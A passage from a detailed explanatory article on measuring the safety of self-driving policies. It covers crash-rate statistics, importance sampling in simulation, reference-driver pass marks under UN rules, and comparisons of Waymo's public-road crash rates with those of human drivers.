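| Progress | Route completion: learned 98% in Boston and 96% in Singapore; benchmark 90% and 80% | Rewarding a policy for driving less |
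| Severity | Median impact speed in Singapore: learned 4.1 m/s, benchmark 2.6 m/s. Crashes above 8 m/s: 6 and 2. | Treating a scrape like a serious crash |
| Benchmark details | PDM-Closed, public code, 15 proposals, settings fixed before testing. It receives the same information as the learned policy and can't change lanes. No route requires a lane change. | Adjusting the benchmark to suit the result, or choosing one that can't do the task |
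| Exclusions | We removed 12 Singapore routes for both policies because the vehicle started in contact with an object, and replaced them before looking at any results. None in Boston. | Dropping inconvenient crashes |

Excluding defective tests is reasonable if the same rule applies to every policy. Bulat and colleagues removed one scenario because a vending machine tipped over as soon as the simulator placed it, and another because the oncoming cars crashed into one another before the tested vehicle arrived. A crash by the benchmark isn't enough reason to remove a test. In a different vending machine scenario, their rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, but a learned policy, HiP-AD, passed it cleanly in 20 of 36.

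Reports often include pictures or videos of a few crashes, and the choice of examples can give a false impression. *SceneFactory-3D* (2026), which compares simulated driving on normal and slippery roads, avoids this by setting a rule in advance and showing the first pair of runs that meets it. It also states that the example illustrates one way of failing and isn't representative. (Crash data from public roads need further items, which a checklist called RAVE sets out.)

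## Estimating crash rates when crashes are rare

In most of the simulated tests described so far, a thousand runs contain enough crashes to compare two policies. But human drivers in Michigan crash only about three times per million miles. A policy as safe as they are would probably not crash in a thousand runs, and neither would a good benchmark policy.

### How many miles ordinary testing takes

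Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate how safe they are. The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, so a safer vehicle has to drive further before anyone can measure its safety. To estimate a crash rate to within a fraction *δ* of its true value, with 95% confidence, a test needs about (1.96/*δ*)² crashes. The distance is therefore

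miles ≈ (1.96/*δ*)² / crashes per mile

Estimating a crash rate to within 20% takes 96 crashes. At 3 crashes per million miles, that is 96/0.000003, or 32 million miles, of driving. Kalra and Paddock's example fleet, 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about a year and a half to cover that distance. An estimate to within 50% still takes about 5 million miles.

Showing that a policy is safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true crash rate is 20% below 3 per million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 41 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% improvement in that rate would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet.

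Driving in simulation is safe and cheap, but crashes are still rare. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In each run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The benchmark, a plain IDM policy, crashed in 40.1% of its runs. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. It clearly did better than the benchmark in this test, but its crash rate could still be as high as 0.15%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

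Warner and colleagues then used two methods that learn which perception errors lead to a crash. One made the truck crash in about 95% of 300 runs and the other in about 3%. These percentages aren't crash rates, because the methods search for errors that cause crashes. The first method also tended to find the same failure pattern repeatedly. These searches help find faults, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often each dangerous situation would occur in normal driving.

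### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in a test and then corrects the result for the change. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used it to test a simulated car's response to unsafe lane changes. They estimated that 1,000 miles in their simulation contained the challenges of 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. A related study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), refers to the correction as "skewing back" the results. The procedure is as follows:

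1. Build a model of normal traffic that includes how often other drivers behave dangerously.
2. Make the dangerous behaviour more frequent, and run the policy in this altered traffic.
3. Give each run a weight, which is its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic.
4. Add up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, and divide by the total number of runs.

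As a formula, with *cᵢ* equal to 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't,

crash rate ≈ (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *wₙcₙ*)/*n*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of run *i*.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 runs in normal traffic. The policy crashes in 30% of those runs and never in the others, so its true crash rate is 3 per 100,000 runs. In the altered traffic, a car cuts in dangerously in half of the runs.

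| | Runs with a cut-in | Runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in normal traffic | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of runs in altered traffic | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Crashes in 1,000 altered runs | 150 | 0 |

The estimate is 150 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00003, or 3 crashes per 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 3.4. Ordinary testing would take nearly 6 million runs to reach the same precision.

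### When the estimate goes wrong

Suppose the policy also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 runs without a cut-in, perhaps because it misjudges a parked lorry. Its true crash rate is then 4 per 100,000. If the testers had put a cut-in into every run, these extra crashes could never happen in the test, and the estimate would stay at about 3 per 100,000 however many runs they added.

With cut-ins in only half of the runs, the extra crashes can still occur, but a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 0.5% chance of containing one. Without one, the estimate is about 3 per 100,000, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 3.4 that excludes the true rate of 4. With one, the estimate rises to about 203 per 100,000, because that crash has 10,000 times the weight of a crash after a cut-in. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 4 per 100,000 over many repeated tests, but nearly every individual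 estimate is misleading.

Testers can check for dominant runs by calculating the effective number of crashes:

(sum of the crashes' weights)² / (sum of their squared weights)

The 150 crashes with equal weights have an effective number of 150. Adding one crash with a weight of 2 reduces the effective number to about 1, which clearly shows that the estimate depends on a single run. A high effective number is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because it is calculated only from crashes that occurred in the test.

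In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a failure of this kind in simulated overtaking. Testers usually don't know in advance where a policy crashes, so they design the altered traffic around a stand-in policy whose behaviour they know. Here the stand-in drove more cautiously than the tested IDM policy, and the estimate never reached the crash rate that ordinary testing had established. Yang and colleagues explain that traffic designed around a cautious stand-in can omit situations in which a less cautious policy crashes.

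Combining three stand-ins solved the problem for all three policies tested. The table shows how many runs it took to estimate each crash rate to within about 30%. The last column is for a mix of stand-ins adjusted to suit each policy.

| Policy | Normal traffic | Three stand-ins, equal mix | Three stand-ins, adjusted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| IDM, other settings | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
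| Learned | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

In a comparison with a benchmark policy, altered traffic designed around IDM may expose most of the situations in which IDM crashes but few of those in which a learned policy crashes. The learned policy's estimated crash rate would then probably be too low. A fair comparison needs altered traffic built from several stand-in policies, including at least one that drives roughly like the learned policy.

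### Altering only one vehicle at a time

On longer drives, a few runs also dominate the estimate, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for every decision that the testers altered. If they make each of 10 decisions twice as likely as normal, the weight is 1/1,024. With 100 such decisions, it is less than 1 in 10^30. Small differences between runs then produce enormous differences in weight.

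In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by altering only the most dangerous vehicle at critical moments and otherwise letting traffic behave normally. To identify that vehicle, they consider every manoeuvre each nearby vehicle could make, and multiply the probability that a human driver would make it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. They add up these products for each vehicle and choose the one with the highest total.

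This works because most crashes involve only a few vehicles. Feng and colleagues cite US figures for 2018, when about 91.5% of deaths in motor vehicle crashes occurred in those with one or two vehicles. A pile-up that depends on several unusual decisions by different drivers would still be hard to find this way.

Another method, subset simulation, divides a rare event into more common steps, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes as replacing one difficult estimate with several easier ones. Suppose a policy comes within 10 metres of a dangerously moving car in 1% of runs, 1% of those encounters get within 2 metres, and 30% of those closer encounters end in a crash. The crash rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 per 100,000 runs, though none of the three steps is especially rare.

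### The University of Michigan's test of Autoware

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere published a two-part study that applies Feng and colleagues' method to a complete driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results. The tests took place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The traffic came from TeraSim, an open-source simulator that Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced.

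#### The model of normal traffic

The simulated drivers choose their actions with probabilities learned from recordings of real driving, and they also make mistakes. At each moment, a driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a car running a red light. Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted how often each kind of mistake occurred until the simulated crashes resembled real crash statistics.

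In a check against Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The mix of crash types in the simulation was also close to that in Ann Arbor.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had tuned the drivers' mistakes to crash statistics. The tuning succeeded, but a model can produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons. The figure of 3.00 is also for all of Michigan, while the simulation covers a small network of urban streets. Liu and colleagues had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

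#### The result

The tested system, Autoware.Universe, drove about 3,500 laps in the altered traffic. Each lap ended when the vehicle crashed or finished the route. After weighting, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

Autoware is an open-source system with separate modules for perception, planning and control, rather than one learned policy. The result therefore isn't evidence about learned policies in general. The researchers also bypassed the perception module and gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so misread sensor data can't explain the crashes.

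Some of the problems came from identifiable faults. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path, which led to several crashes. At one junction, it stopped for a car facing a red light because its predictions ignored traffic lights. Another fault found in the tests left the vehicle stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers have since fixed it.

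The factor of 1,000 depends on the human crash rate as well as Autoware's. Sun and colleagues earlier estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware and used a human rate of 1.86 per million, which gave a factor of about 2,000. The two factors differ more because the human rate changed than because Autoware's did. Official records also miss many minor crashes. If the true human rate were twice the recorded one, as Kalra and Paddock roughly estimate for the United States, Autoware would still crash about 500 times as often as human drivers.

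Importance sampling isn't really necessary at a rate as high as 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Ordinary simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles, enough for a precision of 20%. A policy that crashes about as rarely as people do would be a harder test of the method, because the estimate would depend more on whether the altered traffic includes the particular situations that policy handles badly.

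The team also drove a real car equipped with Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles. The car had several kinds of crash with them, as in the simulation, but the team didn't estimate a crash rate from these few laps.

### Combining many simulated runs with few real ones

Importance sampling can't correct a simulator's errors in how the vehicle drives or how others respond. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses real runs to correct for these errors. Each real run is also simulated, giving a pair of results, and many more situations are run only in simulation.

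The simulations show whether the real runs happened to be easier or harder than usual. Suppose a vehicle stays an average of 10.0 metres from the nearest car in its real runs. The simulated copies of those runs average 10.5 metres, but a much larger set of simulated runs averages 9.5. The real runs were probably easier than usual, so the method lowers the real average:

estimate = real average − *β* × (average of simulated copies − average of extra simulations)

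The number *β* depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. With *β* = 0.8, the estimate is 10.0 − 0.8 × 1.0, or 9.2 metres. A constant error in the simulator doesn't affect the estimate, because it appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

With the best choice of *β*, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*n* + *k*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between paired results, *n* is the number of pairs and *k* is the number of extra simulations. Luo and colleagues had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations of driving at junctions. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%. The 138 real runs gave as precise an estimate as 807 real runs would have given without the simulations.

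The benefit depends on a good simulator. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the variance fell by just 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation, and the variance then fell by about 6%.

For driving, the real-world measurements were the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane, not crashes. A set of 138 real runs would probably contain no crashes, making it impossible to measure the correlation between real and simulated crashes. Even if that correlation were known to be 0.9, unlimited simulation would reduce the required real driving by only 81%, from the 32 million miles calculated earlier to about 6 million.

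The method also assumes that the real and simulated runs sample the same mix of situations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations, which would break this assumption. If the real runs all came from Boston and the extra simulations from Singapore, the correction would not separate the effect of easier runs from the effect of a different city.

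### What "unbiased" means in unfamiliar conditions

An importance sampling estimate is unbiased if its average over many repeated tests equals the policy's crash rate in the modelled traffic, but it may still be biased for real traffic. Liu and colleagues state that the simulated drivers' behaviour and crash frequency should both match real driving data. Their Autoware result applies to daytime driving in good weather, on simulated streets with a 30 mph speed limit, among drivers modelled on humans.

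Some differences between the model and the road are easy to correct. In the invented example, suppose that dangerous cut-ins are five times as common in another city, so the policy's true crash rate there is 15 per 100,000 runs. The original weights would still give 3 per 100,000, but the testers can recalculate them without new runs. Each run with a cut-in now has a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, and the same 150 crashes give the correct rate of 15 per 100,000. This works only if someone has measured how common cut-ins are in the new city and if cut-ins are no harder to avoid there.

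Reweighting can't account for situations that the model never produces. If a model contains only right-hand traffic, left-hand traffic has a probability of zero, and more runs won't produce it. The same applies to the walls and crocodiles in *Fail2Drive*. The confidence interval around the estimate will keep shrinking as runs are added, even though the runs contain no information about these conditions.

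Simulated crashes can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that generated crashes may involve drivers who stay aggressive throughout, move in physically implausible ways or never react to an emergency. A simulated driver who never brakes turns near misses into crashes, which makes the estimated crash rate too high. Leaving out a common human mistake makes it too low. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that publish failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real outcomes.

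People may also respond differently to automated vehicles than to human drivers. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then moved off very slowly. The car behind failed to react in time and hit it. Whether a real driver would also have crashed depends on how people respond to such hesitant driving, which may be rare in recordings of human traffic.

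Running a benchmark policy in the same modelled traffic doesn't remove these problems. Suppose a learned policy crashes in 3 of every 100,000 runs, always after a cut-in, and the benchmark crashes in 4, always while merging. The learned policy looks slightly safer. In a city with five times as many dangerous cut-ins and the same amount of merging, the learned policy's crash rate would be 15 per 100,000 and the benchmark's would still be 4. A table of crash rates and weights by type of situation would let others recalculate the comparison for their own roads.

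## What a difference in crash rate means for deployment

Suppose developers retrain the learned policy from the invented example, and it now crashes on 30 of the 1,000 Singapore routes, compared with 40 for the benchmark policy. Concluding from this that the policy is safe enough for Singapore's roads requires assuming that the benchmark is safe enough, the tests resemble real driving there, the simulator is accurate, and the learned policy's crashes are no more severe than the benchmark's.

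### From fewer crashes to safe enough

We can write the policy's crash rate relative to human drivers as

policy/humans = (policy/benchmark) × (benchmark/humans)

The simulated test measures only the ratio of the policy's crash rate to the benchmark's, which is 0.75 here. The ratio of the benchmark's crash rate to that of human drivers is usually unknown and can be very large. For example, Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times the human rate, so a policy with three quarters of Autoware's crash rate would crash about 750 times as often as human drivers.

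The tests may also differ from the driving the vehicle would do in service. Developers often choose test situations to cover many kinds of danger, without matching how often each one occurs. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes a test whose situations aren't weighted by frequency, because its purpose isn't to estimate an overall crash rate. A policy that crashes less than the benchmark on such a test could crash more on real roads, where the mix of situations is different.

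Simulator errors cancel out of a comparison only if they affect both policies equally. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², but a wet road allows only 5 m/s². A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 10 m/s needs 6.25 metres to stop in the simulator and 10 metres on the wet road. A learned policy that starts braking 8 metres away stops in time in the simulator but crashes on the wet road, while a benchmark policy that starts braking 12 metres away stops in time in both cases. Waymo looks for such errors by also running some of its simulated situations on a test track.

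A policy with fewer crashes overall can still have a greater number of serious ones. If 15 of the learned policy's 30 crashes happened above 8 m/s, but only 4 of the benchmark's 40 did, most people would consider the benchmark safer.

### Ranking versions and finding regressions

A relative result is still useful for choosing between versions of the same policy, because developers only need to know which version crashes less. The older version can serve as the benchmark. The two versions usually share a vehicle and sensors and drive similarly, so many simulator errors affect them about equally.

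The comparison can also expose a regression, a situation that an older version handled better than a newer one. Suppose the retrained policy cuts total crashes from 60 to 30, but crashes on 9 of the 40 routes with roundabouts, where the old version crashed on 1. Engineers should investigate the regression even if the simulator exaggerates how dangerous roundabouts are.

Waymo aims to finish its collision tests within several weeks of identifying a candidate software version, so it runs most of them in simulation.

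The ranking can be wrong if developers trained the new version on the same tests or used them to choose it. The new version may then have adapted to quirks of the simulator, much as PPO adapted to traffic made up of copies of itself. Testing on new routes and with a different traffic model helps check for this.

### How a reference driver sets a pass mark

UN Regulation 157 uses reference driver models to determine which crashes an automated lane-keeping system should avoid. It applies to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers speeds up to 130 km/h and requires that the system not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The system must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one.

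The regulation doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable" with a number. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose setting a limit on how often a vehicle may meet a situation outside the tested range:

situations per hour × share outside the tested range = limit per hour

If other cars cut in 5 times per hour and the limit is one untested cut-in per 1,000 hours, the tests have to cover 99.98% of cut-ins. If the limit is one per 100 hours, they have to cover only 99.8%, but the additional untested cut-ins are likely to include some of the most dangerous. The frequencies should come from the roads where the system will operate, because a test range based on German motorways may be too narrow for a city where drivers cut in more closely.

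De Gelder and Op den Camp also treat "preventable" as a matter of degree. They simulate each situation many times with random variation to estimate the probability that an attentive driver avoids the crash. Regulators would then have to choose the probability above which a crash counts as preventable.

#### Changing the response time

Response time strongly affects where the pass mark lies. If a slower car suddenly cuts in, a driver who can only brake needs a gap of about

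closing speed × response time + (closing speed)²/(2 × braking rate)

For a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 7.6 m/s², the results are:

| Response time | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 12.6 m |
| 1.15 seconds | 18.1 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 21.6 m |

If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, a simulated driver who responds in 0.6 seconds avoids the crash, but one who takes 1.15 seconds doesn't. An automated vehicle that crashed here would fail a benchmark based on the faster driver, but not one based on the slower driver.

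Settings other than response time also matter. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) tested four driver models in situations from drone recordings of German motorways. The models include the two UN reference drivers: the "careful and competent" driver, which brakes late, and the Fuzzy Safety Model, which can brake gently earlier. The table shows how often each model crashed.

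| Model | A car cuts in | The car ahead changes lane, revealing a slower one | The car ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent driver (UN) | 14.9% | 0.8% | 27.0% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model (UN) | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Minimum braking rule from Regulation 157 | 9.6% | 2.4% | 45.7% |

When the car ahead brakes, the careful and competent driver model crashes almost 90 times as often as the other UN model. A manufacturer that chose the careful and competent driver model as its standard would have far more crashes excused. The minimum braking rule has a response time of only 0.35 seconds, but it crashes most often when the car ahead brakes, because it doesn't account for that car's deceleration and so starts braking too late.

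#### Changing the scenario settings

The crash percentages also depend on how de Gelder and Op den Camp set up the scenarios. The original recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so they simulated each situation with ten following gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. The models would probably have crashed less often without the shortest gaps.

Regulation 157's method describes each situation with a few numbers, such as the cars' speeds. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared such simplified situations with the recorded movements. When they assumed that a car changes lane instantly, the simulated driver had less time to react and generally failed more often. When they assumed that the car ahead brakes at a steady rate, the simulated driver avoided many of the failures that occurred with the recorded braking.

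The simplification can therefore raise or lower the pass mark. A crash that the simulated driver can't avoid in the simplified version may be avoidable in the recorded one, or the reverse. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend requiring manufacturers to justify their choice of settings.

#### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is already watching the danger when it develops. No one drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

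Waymo simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and then uses the best of the three outcomes. This also gives NIEON an advantage over any human driver, who would have to choose without knowing how each manoeuvre would turn out. In simulations based on real fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it had to respond to another road user's mistake.

Waymo groups its tests by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and requires its vehicle to perform comparably to or better than NIEON in each group, though not in every test. This prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists. A single fault could still be missed in a group's average, so the choice of groups matters.

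A vehicle that passes these tests could still have a high crash rate. The tests cover its responses to other road users' surprising actions, and a crash rate also depends on how often dangerous situations arise:

crashes per mile = dangerous situations per mile × share that end in a crash

If a vehicle is half as likely as a human driver to crash in each dangerous situation but gets into three times as many of them, it will crash 50% more often. A policy that brakes unpredictably could have this problem.

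### The UN rules on fully autonomous driving

The UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for broader rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Unlike Regulation 157, these rules also cover city driving and vehicles without a human driver. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the draft UN Regulation. It will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

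The new rules contain no maximum crash rate or benchmark policy. According to the forum's report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance that would let manufacturers explain how they apply the requirement to match a competent human driver. They could use a reference driver model, assess the vehicle's behaviour in another way, or combine methods, with no presumption that any one method is better.

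A manufacturer can use simulated comparisons as part of its evidence only if it shows that the simulator is credible. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a parallel draft, adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. A lower crash rate than PDM-Closed would not be enough on its own to meet most of these requirements.

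### Waymo's crash rate on public roads

Crash records from public roads avoid the problems of simulated traffic and unproven benchmark policies, but they need a fair comparison with human drivers. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published such a comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four areas where Waymo ran cars without a human driver.

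Companies had to report even very minor contacts to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted uncertain cases as reportable, which raises Waymo's crash rate.

The study found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the driverless rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The table uses the study's counts to show how much the result depends on which incidents are included.

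| Waymo incidents included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Counting all 372 incidents would be unfair to Waymo because the human figure leaves out most contacts of this kind. The other two rows are more informative, and Waymo's crash rate is far below the human rate whether or not the uncertain cases are counted.

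To check their judgements, Teoh and colleagues looked at which reports mentioned police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the incidents they considered clearly reportable, 42% of the uncertain ones and 16% of the rest.

The results differ between cities. In the table below, the ratio is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, and the intervals are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

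| Area | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.63) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.13 to 3.7) |

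Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 71% lower in Los Angeles. The overall reduction of 68% doesn't depend much on the mix of cities. At local human crash rates, human drivers covering the same mileage in each city would have had about 192 crashes in total. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The study describes a complete driving service, including remote staff who can help the cars in unusual situations, so it doesn't show how safely any single learned policy would drive alone. The results also don't apply to other companies, because only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

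### Two crashes in Austin

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study itself gives 3%, probably because of rounding. This result comes from only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have averaged 1.9 police-reported crashes over the same distance.

The 95% interval for Waymo's Austin rate runs from 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. One fewer crash would have put the measured rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

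If Waymo's true crash rate in Austin were the same as its overall rate of 1.28, Waymo would need to drive about 4.4 million miles in the city to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate there is below the human rate. It had driven about an eighth of that distance there by the end of 2024.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin. It reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, 84% below the human benchmark of 3.25. The rate corresponds to 11 crashes, so the 95% interval is about 0.26 to 0.93 per million miles, well below the benchmark.

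The IIHS study and Waymo's later figures cover different kinds of crashes, so the later figures don't show that Waymo's cars became safer after 2024. IIHS counted crashes that a person would probably report to the police, with or without an injury, and neither of the two Austin crashes in its study involved one. Waymo's figure comes from the company's own analysis and covers only crashes with a reported or alleged injury, however minor.

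Waymo also had no crashes in Austin with a serious injury or a death. At the human benchmark rate of 0.17 per million miles, we would expect about 3.6 such crashes. Zero is encouraging, but a fleet whose true rate equalled the benchmark would still have about a 3% chance of having none.

### Matching the human benchmark

Teoh, Kidd and others wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which gives recommendations for comparisons of this kind. Waymo reports that the checklist is being developed into an international standard.

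A fair comparison uses the same area and types of road for driverless cars and human drivers. IIHS and Waymo both leave out freeways, because Waymo's cars drove few or no driverless miles on them in the periods studied. IIHS uses the human crash rate for each whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars didn't operate at the time. Waymo starts with the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most. Busy central districts usually have higher human crash rates, so this weighting tends to raise the benchmark.

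The two crash rates must also use the same unit, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving about 3.3 vehicles. A company's crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the company look worse than it is.

Under-reporting mainly affects the human figures. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. IIHS made no such adjustment, because it had already removed the Waymo incidents that a person probably wouldn't report.

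These choices lead to two very different human benchmarks for injury crashes. The table compares them with Waymo's injury rate up to June 2026, with all rates per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human rate, IIHS | Human benchmark, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, IIHS human rate | Waymo's reduction, its own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.95 | 58% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 1.27 | 6.71 | 47% | 90% |
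| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 50% | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 1.42 | 3.25 | 63% | 84% |

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times IIHS's figure. The under-reporting adjustment explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of area. The comparison between Waymo's rate and IIHS's human rates is rough, because the years differ and Waymo's count includes injuries that the police might never hear about. Still, Waymo's rate is lower than both human rates in all four places.

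Some differences are harder to adjust for. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data don't show when people drove. A human-driven car also always has someone inside who could be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty. This lowers Waymo's injury rate even if its crashes are no milder. Waymo points out that the number of crashes in which an airbag opened doesn't depend on whether its cars were occupied, and it reports an 82% reduction in these crashes too.

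Human drivers as a group are a modest standard, because their crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human rate doesn't by itself make a driverless service safe. Waymo similarly relies on its safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and uses its crash statistics as a check after release.

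### Why differences between cities don't measure distribution shift

In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. This difference between the cities does not establish that San Francisco was less familiar to Waymo's cars. Waymo had offered a public service in both cities for years, and the study contains no information about which city's data the company used for training.

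Most of the difference comes from the human rates. Waymo's crash rate was only 42% higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, which could easily be due to chance with 25 and 31 crashes. The human rate was almost twice as high in Phoenix, perhaps partly because Arizona drivers had to report crashes with $300 of damage, while the threshold in California was $1,000.

Waymo's injury benchmarks reverse the order of the two cities, with a reduction of 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. If the difference between cities measured distribution shift, changing the human benchmark shouldn't change which city appears less familiar to the driving policy.

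The software changes over time too. Waymo's totals combine many versions, and a city where most of the driving is recent has a larger share of its miles with newer software. In the IIHS study, all the Austin miles are from 2024, while the Phoenix miles go back to 2021.

A better measurement would test one software version in a city that contributed to its training data and in another that didn't, with matched human benchmarks in both. The human benchmark would have the same role and the same weakness as the benchmark policy in the excess rise. For example, left-hand traffic could be very difficult for a policy trained only in Boston, but the human crash rate in Singapore wouldn't correct for that difficulty because drivers there are used to driving on the left.

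### What each result permits

Different results justify different next steps:

| Result | Reasonable next step | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes than a rule-based benchmark in shifted simulations | Further testing, on a track or with a safety driver | How the policy compares with human drivers |
| Performance at least equal to an attentive reference driver in every group of tests, in a simulator checked against track tests | Limited release with monitoring, if the rest of the safety case is sound | How often dangerous situations arise on real roads |
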